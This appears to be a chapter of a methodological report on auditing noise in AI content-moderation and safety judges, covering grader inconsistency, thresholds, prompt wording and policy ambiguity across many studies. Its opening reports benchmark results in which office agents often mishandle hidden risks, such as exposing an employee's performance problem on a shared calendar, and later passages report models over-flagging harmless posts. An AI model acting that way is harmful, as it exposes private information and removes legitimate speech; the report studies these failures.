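*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on office tasks with a hidden risk. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent should keep the reason off the shared calendar. Each model attempted 110 tasks five times each. GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 9.1%.

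A low figure here doesn't necessarily mean a model is inconsistent, because it could be unsafe every time. For two of the models, the paper gives the share of tasks with at least one safe attempt: 46.4% for Gemini and 51.8% for DeepSeek. Subtracting the share of tasks that were safe on every attempt gives flip rates of about 23% and 43%. These rates are high partly because the tasks were chosen to be difficult and partly because an agent takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them, so policy decisions on single posts should be steadier.

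Models can decide clear cases the same way every time. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 biology requests that any safe model should refuse, with five attempts each at temperature 0.7. Seven models refused all 75 times, though for the four from Anthropic, the provider's filter produced the refusals. Qwen3 Next 80B refused 36 times. That total could come from a model that always refuses seven of the requests and almost never refuses the others, or from one that refuses each request about half the time. An audit should therefore publish the results for each request as well as the total.

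Average accuracy can stay stable across runs even when many individual decisions change, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Waibl and colleagues ran their content moderation tests five times and called the variation between runs negligible, because no system's accuracy had a standard deviation above 0.74 percentage points. On a set of 1,400 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.74 points would result if about 430 of the decisions were coin tosses and the rest never changed. The real number was probably far lower, since the set excludes borderline prompts, but this can't be confirmed from accuracy alone.

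### When the grader is noisy

If the platform's model must answer "remove" or "keep", a simple program can count the decisions. Refusals need a grader to decide whether a response such as "I can't help with that, but here is some general background" counts as a refusal. If the grader is inconsistent, a steady model can look noisy.

In Larsen's study, the measured flip rate depended on which model graded the answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a flip rate of 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the grader and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B graded the same answers. On 35,005 answers from two of the tested models, the graders agreed 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. In the most common disagreement, Llama 70B labelled the answer a refusal and Haiku labelled it partial compliance. In 946 cases, one grader labelled the answer a refusal and the other labelled it full compliance.

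Larsen then isolated some of the grader's own noise by looking at requests that received five identical answers at temperature 0. These made up 73% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 18% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B. Any difference between the labels on identical answers must come from the grader. Haiku gave mixed labels to 1 of the 643 sets of identical Llama answers and 9 of the 154 sets of identical Qwen answers.

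Those 9 are a small part of the 81 requests on which Qwen appeared to change its decision at temperature 0. But Larsen could check Haiku's consistency only on requests with identical answers. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would give mixed labels to about 51 of the 876, even if Qwen never changed a decision. Haiku's inconsistency may therefore account for much of Qwen's apparent noise at temperature 0, though it seems to account for very little of Llama's. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

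Other work confirms that temperature affects graders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured flip rates for two older models used as graders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. A low temperature makes sense for a grader because it is used to measure and doesn't need to reproduce how a model behaves in live use.

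A consistent grader can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that mark essays and found that sampling temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, but hardly affected how strict each model was. Averaging a harsh model's repeated scores makes the result more precise without correcting the harshness.

Graders may also react to differences that don't matter. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by asking whether passages favoured one of two people, then adding typos, slang or missing punctuation. At a realistic level of errors, between 0.7% and 12.3% of the labels changed, depending on the grader and the type of error. Most changes went from "neither" to one of the two people. Repeated answers from a model rarely differ by typos, but they often differ in wording. A grader that is sensitive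 to punctuation may well be sensitive to wording too, and checks on identical answers cannot detect that.

In Kadadekar's study, automatic scoring initially showed that batching changed 0.51% of safety labels. One reviewer then read 63 of the changed answers and judged that only 17 contained a real change in behaviour. In many of the others, the model had refused both times, but in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it depends on one person's judgment.

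Grader error also complicates the results for office agents. Li, Luu and colleagues checked their grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 300 attempts, and it matched the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. The reviewers saw the grader's verdicts before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement. If a grader made independent errors on 10% of attempts, a model that behaved identically five times would receive mixed labels on 41% of tasks, close to DeepSeek's 43%. Errors on safe attempts cannot have been both that frequent and independent, because even a perfectly safe model would then be unlikely to score much above 59%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.7%. But some of the apparent inconsistency may still come from grader error.

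Using several graders helps only if the rule for combining their labels is sound. Weidener and colleagues used three, and all three gave different labels to 257 of 12,684 answers. The paper concludes that the graders disagreed about the type of refusal, not whether the model had refused, because the final label was a refusal or non-response in 256 of these cases. But the researchers recorded the strictest label whenever all three graders differed. Only two of the five possible labels count as complying, so three different labels always include at least one that does not. The rule therefore makes the result almost automatic, and the result does not show that the graders agreed on whether the model had refused.

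### Separating the grader's noise from the model's

Reliability coefficients cannot do this job alone. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compared a grader's verdicts on science answers with verdicts known to be correct. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the grader and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. It mostly reflected the set of answers, so it could not show that the grader was wrong 4.7% of the time. An auditor needs to vary the grader or compare it with trusted labels, and preferably both:

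1. Grade identical answers twice, in separate calls. Suppose two answers to the same request get different labels 16% of the time, while two gradings of one answer differ 4% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, halving these rates gives variances of 0.08 and 0.02. A quarter of the apparent occasion noise is then the grader's own inconsistency, and the remaining 0.06 comes from differences between the answers.

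2. Reword the grader's instructions slightly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, add typos, line breaks and synonyms to a grader's prompt, and compare the grader with people only if its scores stay stable. This shows whether the labels depend on details of the prompt that should not matter.

3. Label the same answers with a second grader from another company. The auditor should report the flip rate under each grader, and again using only the answers on which they agree. In Larsen's study, that restriction reduced the rate for two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. The difference is not a measure of grader noise, because graders disagree most about borderline answers, and a model that really wavers will produce more of those.

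4. Have at least two people label a sample without seeing the grader's labels. The sample should include requests whose labels changed and requests whose labels did not, since a grader can miss real changes as well as invent false ones. If the auditor samples the changed requests more heavily, the results need weights, as with any enriched sample.

The human labels also show which kind of error the grader makes more often. Zhu's grader counted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer as present but only 0.1% of the present points as missing, a difference that its overall error rate of 4.7% doesn't show. For refusals, the auditor should report how often the grader labels a refusal as compliance and how often it labels compliance as a refusal.

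## Comparing models and prompts to measure level and pattern noise

Repeating a case shows how much one judge varies. To measure how much judges differ from each other, the auditor gives every judge the same cases and the same policy text, again with several calls per case. The auditor first compares the judges' overall removal rates, where any difference is level noise. The auditor then compares their removal rates on particular cases and groups of cases to see whether the order of the judges from strictest to most lenient changes.

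In the audit of the rule against threats, model A removes 62.5% of the posts, C 42.5% and B 37.5%. B removes the joke "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending" in 50% of calls and C in only 10%, while C removes the reply to the councillor in 60% of calls and B never does. This reversal is pattern noise, because if the models differed only in strictness, C would remove every post at least as often as B. Pattern noise can also occur without a reversal. A removes the joke far more often than C, but both remove the reply to the councillor in 60% of calls.

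Some reversals happen by chance. Suppose each rate comes from ten calls. Two equally strict models would produce a split at least as uneven as five removals to one about one time in seven, and a split as uneven as six to none about one time in ninety. The difference over the councillor is therefore fairly secure, but the difference over the joke needs more calls. Among hundreds of posts, a few reversals will look secure by chance, so the auditor should search for reversals in one half of the posts and check them in the other half.

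Groups of posts are usually more informative than single posts because they suggest a cause. The auditor might compare posts about politicians with posts about private individuals, or jokes with complaints, but should choose the groups before seeing the results.

### What moving a threshold can fix

Many moderation models return a score, and the platform removes every post that scores above a threshold. Suppose B and C score the four posts from 0 to 100 and always give the same post the same score.

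| Post | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat to burn down a house | 95 | 90 |
| 2. Joke about spoiling the ending | 50 | 30 |
| 3. Reply to the councillor | 20 | 60 |
| 4. Complaint about parking | 5 | 5 |

With a threshold of 55 for both, B removes only post 1 and C removes posts 1 and 3. Lowering B's threshold to 40 makes B remove post 2 as well. Each model now removes half the posts, so the level noise is gone, but their decisions differ on two posts instead of one.

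Changing a model's threshold changes how far down its ranking it removes posts, but not the ranking itself. B ranks the joke above the reply to the councillor and C ranks them the other way round, so the two models can agree on all four posts only if both remove posts 2 and 3 or both keep them. With thousands of posts and many such reversals, only thresholds that remove nearly everything or nearly nothing guarantee agreement.

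Some models leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a safety model that reasons before its verdict were at zero or one. When the model was limited to wrongly blocking 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content. General-purpose models can have a similar problem. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), changing the threshold hardly affected the results for one such model, Gemma 3 27B. By contrast, the F1 scores of two specialized safety models depended heavily on the threshold and were highest near 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

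A model's strictness can vary even within one set of cases, so no single correction fits them all. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared models' marks with human marks on essays from Brazil's university entrance exam. On average, the models gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Adding the same number of points to every essay would bring the models' average closer to the human average, but push their marks for weak essays further above the human marks.

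That audit also shows the risk of choosing judges by correlation. The models' correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. Taking the same number of points off every essay doesn't change a judge's correlation, so an auditor has to compare the judges' average marks.

### Seven moderation systems on identical sentences

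In the largest comparison of this kind, *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inserted the names of 125 groups into sentence templates such as "All [group] are criminals", sometimes adding a call to violence. Each group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so any difference in results between two groups comes from their names.

Two of the seven systems were moderation endpoints, from OpenAI and Mistral, which return scores and flags for a text. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The last was Google's Perspective API, an older service that returns a score but no flag.

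Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.797 for Mistral Large, 0.569 for GPT-4o and 0.514 for Perspective. These level differences in scores don't translate directly into different rates of removal. An endpoint's score represents its confidence that a text breaks the rules, while the language models rated how hateful the text was. The endpoints also seem to use different thresholds for flagging a text. Fasching and Lelkes infer from the results that Mistral's threshold is 0.629 and OpenAI's is about 0.40, which would partly offset OpenAI's lower scores.

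Pattern differences also appear in the averages for particular groups. The table shows average scores for hateful sentences about two groups, from the six systems with published figures for both.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
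| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint gave the lowest scores of the six for one group and the second-highest for the other. Each average covers thousands of sentences, so occasion noise can't explain the change in rank.

When the variance between systems in this table is split as in the example with models A, B and C, 85% comes from level differences and 15% from pattern differences. Most of the level part comes from Mistral's endpoint, which scores almost everything near the maximum. Without it, the split is 43% level and 57% pattern. Two groups are far too few for a general estimate, but one unusual judge can dominate the result, so an auditor should recalculate the split with each judge left out in turn.

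The score at which a system flags a sentence also varies with the group the sentence attacks. The general language models gave a score and a yes-or-no flag together, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the threshold at which each model starts to flag more often than not. For Mistral Large, the threshold was around 0.4 for Christians and "woke people", around 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. For Claude and GPT-4o, the threshold was effectively zero for the most severe anti-Black slur, meaning they flagged nearly every sentence containing it.

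Some of these estimates are unreliable. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, and when a model flags nearly everything, there are few unflagged sentences to use in estimating its threshold. A high threshold doesn't mean weak protection if the scores are also high. The two endpoints kept the same threshold for every group, but OpenAI's still treated the groups in the table very differently because its scores varied between them.

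A platform could try to remove these differences by setting a separate threshold for each group, but even if it could justify that to its users, the systems would still rank sentences about the same group differently. For example, Claude gave average scores of 0.855 to 0.998 to sentences that pair a slur against Black people with praise, such as "All [slur] are great people", while OpenAI's endpoint gave them 0.018 to 0.142. Claude seems to count the slur itself as hateful, while OpenAI's endpoint seems to give more weight to the friendly wording.

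The seven systems did not share a policy. Fasching and Lelkes left out any definition of hate speech to see what each system would do by default, and the endpoints follow their makers' own rules. As with the nine classifiers that labelled YouTube comments, the differences between the systems are noise only for an organization that wants one rule and might have used any of them.

Some systems have built-in policies, so an auditor can't give every judge the same policy text. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems and Perspective, which is being retired, on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use with pride. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt responded to added definitions, and their explanations changed more than their decisions. An auditor should test systems with built-in policies separately.

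Chance and Chang compared the systems' decisions with community members' judgments and found that all the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

### Equally accurate classifiers that disagree

Judges can differ even when they come from the same training process. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed set the starting values of the classifier's final layer and the order of the training examples, neither of which relates to policy. The researchers kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published classifier of the same type.

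For 34.2% of the posts in four test collections, at least two of the 35 versions disagreed. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of posts. For a second type of classifier, with 16 versions, at least two versions disagreed on 23.9% of posts, and a random pair disagreed on 6.9%. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when models with similar overall accuracy make conflicting predictions about individual cases.

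The larger figures depend on the number of versions, just as a flip rate depends on the number of repeats. Part of the difference between 34.2% and 23.9% arises because 35 versions have more chances to disagree than 16, so the pairwise figures are better for comparing the two types.

A trained classifier of this kind gives the same answer every time it processes the same post, so none of the disagreement is occasion noise. Much of it is probably pattern noise, but some may be level noise, because equally accurate versions can differ in strictness. For example, one version might wrongly remove 50 posts while another wrongly keeps 50.

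Disagreement rates varied with the group a post attacked. Versions of the first type of classifier conflicted on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of posts attacking women or men. Versions of the second type conflicted on racist posts more than twice as often as on posts attacking women or men. People in the affected groups therefore get less predictable protection. The figures don't cover who wrote the posts, but if people in these groups use similar language among themselves, decisions about their own posts may also be less consistent.

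The test collections make conflicting decisions look more common than they would be in ordinary traffic. Their creators designed several to be difficult for classifiers, and the published classifier was right on 83% of posts in one collection but 58% to 68% in the other three. Gomez and colleagues found that the versions disagreed more on posts that divided human annotators, but also disagreed on posts where the annotators were unanimous, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the conflicts.

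### Several models with Bluesky's policy

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* is closer to a proper noise audit because the models worked from the written policy of one platform, Bluesky. The researchers used two kinds of prompt. The instruction prompt contained the full policy of about 3,000 words. The example prompt contained short definitions and past decisions, usually ten for each type of violation and ten for safe posts.

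The table shows the share of about 1,000 randomly chosen posts that each model flagged. The instruction figures for the first four models are approximate because they come from the published precision and recall. The example figures are for the most typical past decisions of each type.

| Model | Flagged with instructions | Flagged with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.4% | 21.8% |
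| Gemma 4 | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 23.1% |

Human reviewers flagged 2.7% of posts. With instructions, the strictest model in the table flagged a little over twice as many posts as the most lenient. With examples, it flagged almost eight times as many, so level noise between the models depended heavily on the prompt.

The researchers conclude that the best models do about equally well with instructions or examples, and their F1 scores support this. Gemini scored 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42. But GPT-5.6 flagged about 70% more posts when given examples. It caught more violations but also wrongly flagged more posts, and these changes cancelled out in its F1 score, so an auditor who looked only at F1 would miss a large change in strictness.

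The examples may have encouraged over-flagging because most of them were violations, whereas most real posts are harmless. Some were probably mislabeled, since the human reviewers considered 16% of a sample of Bluesky's flagged posts to be safe. Choosing examples that resembled each post further raised Llama 4's rate, to 49.2%. It also gave each post a different prompt, so the judge changed from case to case.

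Shieldstral, a specialized safety model, flagged 34.2% of the random posts even with the full policy. The researchers asked it about ten types of violation separately and counted a post as flagged if any score reached 0.5. This gave each post ten chances to be flagged, which may explain part of the rate. A higher threshold would reduce it.

Agreement on individual posts was fairly high. On posts that Bluesky had already flagged, the AC1 for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 was 0.78. The researchers also asked each model to quote the rules behind its decision. When the two models agreed on the label, the rules that one cited more often tended to be the ones the other cited more often (a rank correlation of 0.82). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

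This drop is less informative than it seems. A model that labels a post a threat will naturally quote the rule on threats, so different labels lead almost automatically to different citations. The models also chose their quotations after deciding, so the quotations may be justifications for the decision rather than reflect what led to it.

The kinds of rule the models cited are more useful. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. On threats, each model was sometimes the stricter one. Gemma labelled "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, while Qwen called it safe political opinion. When a post said "Kill it with fire!" about a government, Qwen labelled it a threat and Gemma called it harmless exaggeration. Changing a threshold to make either model more lenient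 might resolve one of these disagreements but would not resolve the other.

People could not settle many of these disagreements either. Two of the researchers assessed them, choosing either model, both or neither, and their kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.81 when reviewers labelled the whole collection. When Gemma's label was "sexual" and Qwen's was "porn", the assessors preferred Gemma's in 89% of cases. But when the choice was between "rude" and "safe", they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. The auditor can still measure pattern noise on posts that people can't settle, but can't remove it by picking whichever model is right.

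### Treating the prompt as a judge

If a platform has several prompts for the same policy, the auditor should treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the wording matters, using 2,115 requests that people had typed to create music playlists. GPT-4o-mini decided whether each request broke a rule and, if so, which one. The team rewrote the policy in five ways: with different punctuation, with bullet points, more briefly, at greater length, and in plain language for human annotators.

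The prompt with bullet points was the most accurate and the long prompt the least. The punctuated and brief prompts had almost identical accuracy, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but did better on different types of violation. This is another example of predictive multiplicity, produced here by varying the prompt instead of the random seed.

Two equally accurate prompts can disagree on many requests or on none. If each is wrong on 21% of requests, they might make the same mistakes and never disagree, or make mistakes on entirely different requests and disagree on 42%. Palla and colleagues show that accuracy varies by category, but an auditor would also want to know how many requests get different decisions from the two prompts, and how many get different decisions when the same prompt runs twice.

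At least one of the rewrites changed the policy. The original rule on hate covers requests that "incite violence or hatred", while the long version covers those that "have the potential to incite" them. The long version's rule is broader, so part of its poor result may come from applying a different policy correctly.

Larger models were less sensitive to prompt wording. But even for the most capable models Palla and colleagues tested, two prompts with nearly the same average accuracy differed by about five percentage points on hate.

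Details unrelated to the rule can have larger effects in small models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), models chose between lettered options for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of texts, Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged 26% of the acceptable ones and missed 6% of the violations. After the researchers swapped the letters, it wrongly flagged 4% and missed 46%. Rewording the instruction barely affected its errors on those texts. On another test, rewording alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate from 97% to 49%. A prompt change can therefore create level noise in one model and almost none in another, so the auditor has to test prompts on every model in use.

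Small changes in a policy's wording can also change a model's verdict. In one example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent tried to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the site's terms. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy used "must not" and safe when it used "is prohibited from". The paper separates such changes from justified ones, such as when a borderline marketing email is unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one. However, a single changed verdict could also be occasion noise, so the model needs to be called several times with each wording.

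Other tests have found little sensitivity to prompts. Before their main experiment, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, with ten calls for each combination of model, prompt and sentence. Krippendorff's alpha within each model was above 0.9, although the prompts differed in length and in how they defined hate speech. Different models still disagreed substantially. The choice of prompt may have mattered little because simple template sentences leave less room for interpretation than real requests, or because the models mostly apply a concept of hate speech learned in training, whatever definition the prompt gives.

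High agreement can also hide important changes. In the Bluesky research, 95% of Gemma 4's decisions on random posts stayed the same across four prompts with increasing amounts of policy detail. But Gemma flagged only 3.8% of those posts with the full policy, fewer than the 5% whose decisions changed. Some of these changes were desirable, because the longer prompts contained exceptions that the shorter ones left out.

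To measure the effect of wording alone, the auditor needs two equivalent prompts and repeated calls with each. Suppose two calls to model A give different decisions 15% of the time when they use the same prompt and 21% of the time when they use different prompts. The wording accounts for the extra six percentage points, and the other 15 would remain even if the platform used a single prompt.

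## Telling an unclear policy from an inconsistent model

When models disagree about the reply to the councillor, the policy may be at fault. "Someone ought to run you out of town" is a threat if the policy defines threats as anything that would frighten the target, but not if it defines them only as stated intentions to do harm. The rule "remove threats" alone doesn't specify which definition to use, so two models can both apply it sensibly and reach opposite decisions.

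Two other causes can produce the same figures. The platform may have a principle that protects criticism of public officials, and the two clear principles may conflict over this post. Or one model may be misapplying a clear rule, as it would be if it removed the complaint about parking.

Each cause needs a different fix. If the text is unclear, the policy's owners should choose a reading and write it down. If two principles conflict, they should say which one takes priority. If a model misapplies a clear rule, rewriting the rule probably won't help, and the platform should change the model or its prompt.

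### A test for the three causes

The auditor can separate the causes in four steps, starting with posts on which the models disagree:

1. Compare the reasons. Ask each model which words of the policy it relied on and what they mean. If the models quote the same words but define them differently, the text is probably unclear. If they quote different principles, the principles probably conflict. If one model cites a rule that plainly doesn't cover the post, suspect the model.
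2. Assign one reading to every model by adding it to the prompt, and repeat the calls. Then do the same with the rival reading.
3. Rewrite the rule to state the chosen reading or priority, and test it on new posts.
4. Look at what remains. Disagreement on posts that the new text clearly covers comes from the models.

The reasons are only clues, because a model may write them to fit its decision, as with the rules that models cited under Bluesky's policy. The later steps are more reliable because they change something and measure the effect. Suppose they give these removal rates for the reply to the councillor:

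| Text in the prompt | A | B | C | Chance that two models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 60% | 0% | 60% | 56% |
| "A threat states an intention to do harm" | 10% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| "A threat is anything that would frighten its target" | 100% | 90% | 100% | 7% |

The models largely agree when given either reading of the rule but disagree when given only the original text, so the unclear text caused most of the disagreement. It also caused much of the occasion noise in A and C under the original rule. If C had still removed the post 60% of the time under the narrow reading, the problem would probably be C rather than the rule.

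The auditor should try both readings and include some clear cases, such as a threat to burn down a house. A reading so narrow that nothing counts as a threat would make the models agree, but they would all leave that threat up.

The auditor can have the models apply each rule alone and then the whole policy, to find out whether the problem comes from one rule or from how several rules combine. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models give inconsistent verdicts between these two procedures. In that paper, changing the prompt, training the models and amending the rules reduced the inconsistency, but none of these remedies was perfect.

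*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gives a rough idea of how much inconsistency comes from the models themselves. Its researchers reworded safety policies and sorted the verdicts that changed. Depending on the model, 53% to 72% of the changes involved ambiguous cases or rewordings that were only nearly equivalent. Another 18% to 43% involved clear cases and rewordings the researchers had certified as equivalent. That range may be too high, because one type of rewording moved an exception to the front of the policy and may have made it seem more important. Without that type, the range was 15% to 34%, still a sizeable share that clearer drafting would probably not have prevented.

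### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested both assigned readings and rewritten rules. The researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles for training its Claude models. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. The replies came from 5,000 real conversations in WildChat, a public collection.

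The team measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges says that a reply complies, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they divide evenly. Five judges can produce only three values:

| Split | Entropy | Chance that two of the five differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 | 60% |

Entropy gives slightly more weight to a single dissenting model than the pairwise figure does. It does not show whether the same model always dissents, so it cannot separate level noise from pattern noise. The models ran without random sampling and gave one ruling each, so these figures contain little occasion noise.

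To save compute, He and colleagues first screened all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations. On 20 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of conversations. The most divisive rule required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination. The models split on this rule in 94% of conversations, and the average entropy of 0.81 implies that slightly more than half of those splits were 3 to 2. They split in only 24% of conversations on a rule about opposing torture and slavery.

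Some of this disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues adapted Anthropic's principles. The originals were for choosing which of two replies is better in some respect, and He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single reply. Many chatbot conversations have nothing to do with equality, and it is hard to say whether a reply such as a bread recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. The experiment shows that models disagree about vague requirements, but it doesn't show how much noise entered Claude's training.

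### Giving every judge the same reading

For the five most divisive rules, the team expanded the test to all 5,000 conversations and told the models how to interpret the rule's text. The twelve readings it gave them came mostly from principles that American judges use to interpret statutes. The narrow reading was based on the ordinary meaning of the words, and the broad reading on the rule's purpose. The table gives the average entropy.

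| Rule | No reading assigned | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The best reading for each rule reduced the entropy by between a quarter and a third, but no reading was best for every rule. Telling the models to assume that every word adds something to the rule's meaning worked best overall, reducing the average entropy over the five rules from 0.67 to 0.52.

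Narrowing the set of permitted readings can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that in theory it cannot, because fewer interpretations remain. If ten readings give "compliant" and two give "not compliant", the entropy is 0.65. Keeping only two from each side raises it to 1. The broad reading may have slightly raised entropy in this way for the rule about human control, though the rise from 0.64 to 0.66 is within the margin of error.

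Most of the disagreement between models remained under every reading. The models may not have followed the instruction, or the reading may have left the question open. The equality rule suggests that the choice of reading sometimes mattered little. It divided the models most, yet it was among the rules least sensitive to interpretation within a single model. When one of the five models, Qwen 2.5 32B, applied it under different readings, its decisions hardly changed, with an entropy of at most 0.03.

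By contrast, the torture rule rarely divided the five models, but it was among the three rules for which Qwen's decisions depended most on the reading. Disagreement between models is therefore not enough to show that a text has several plausible readings, and the auditor also needs to try several readings on each model.

### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tested rewriting on the five other rules where Qwen's decisions varied most between readings. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In the more successful method, the team trained this model with a reward that gave 80% of the weight to agreement between the twelve readings and 20% to keeping the text similar to the original, character by character. The best revisions reduced average entropy on the 5,000 conversations from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

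This result isn't comparable with the result of assigning a reading, although it looks far better. The rules were different, and the agreement here was between twelve readings by one model rather than between five models. As the equality rule shows, several models can disagree about a text even when one model is almost perfectly consistent on it.

Some of the agreement also came from changing what the rule required. The original torture rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision required them to "not promote or condone" it. Read literally, the original rules out a bread recipe, but the revision allows it. Nearly any ordinary reply now complies, so there is less to disagree about. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a platform that wanted active opposition to torture would no longer have a rule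 requiring it.

A method based on prompting alone did worse, turning a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Models can apply the new requirement very consistently.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a model to write short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. The same technique would help an auditor catch a rewrite that changes a rule instead of just clarifying it. The auditor can request scenarios that only the old version allows and scenarios that only the new version allows, then show both to the people who own the policy. If they are unhappy with the new outcomes, the rewrite has changed the rule.

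### Scenarios that force a choice between values

Ordinary conversations may seldom bring two principles into conflict, so auditors may have to invent cases that do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started with 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write a request for each that set the two values against each other. The models also wrote two more versions of each request, in which the user clearly favoured one value. One request asked for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. A model would struggle to follow that instruction and also give sound business advice.

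This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A model then placed the twelve answers on that scale. The disagreement score was the larger of two standard deviations of the twelve positions, one for each of the two values. A score of 1.5 or more counted as high.

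The team then checked whether disagreement was a sign of problems in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the whole document and judged whether the answers of OpenAI's five models complied with it. An answer failed if most graders found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

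| Scenarios | At least one of the five fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

In a finer comparison, the share of scenarios on which all five OpenAI models failed rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues interpret these failures as signs of flaws in the specification. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. For example, when a user asks for information that could be dangerous but has legitimate uses, providing it may breach the safety principles, while refusing may breach the instruction to assume good intentions.

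The increases are weaker evidence for that interpretation than they appear. Failures of every kind became more common as disagreement rose. Among scenarios with at least one failure, the share in which all five models failed was only slightly higher where OpenAI's models disagreed (6.2%) than in the random sample (4.6%). In about 95% of the scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed, at least one answer passed, so the graders thought the specification could be satisfied. Disagreement is a good way to find cases worth reading, but it does not establish that the specification contradicts itself.

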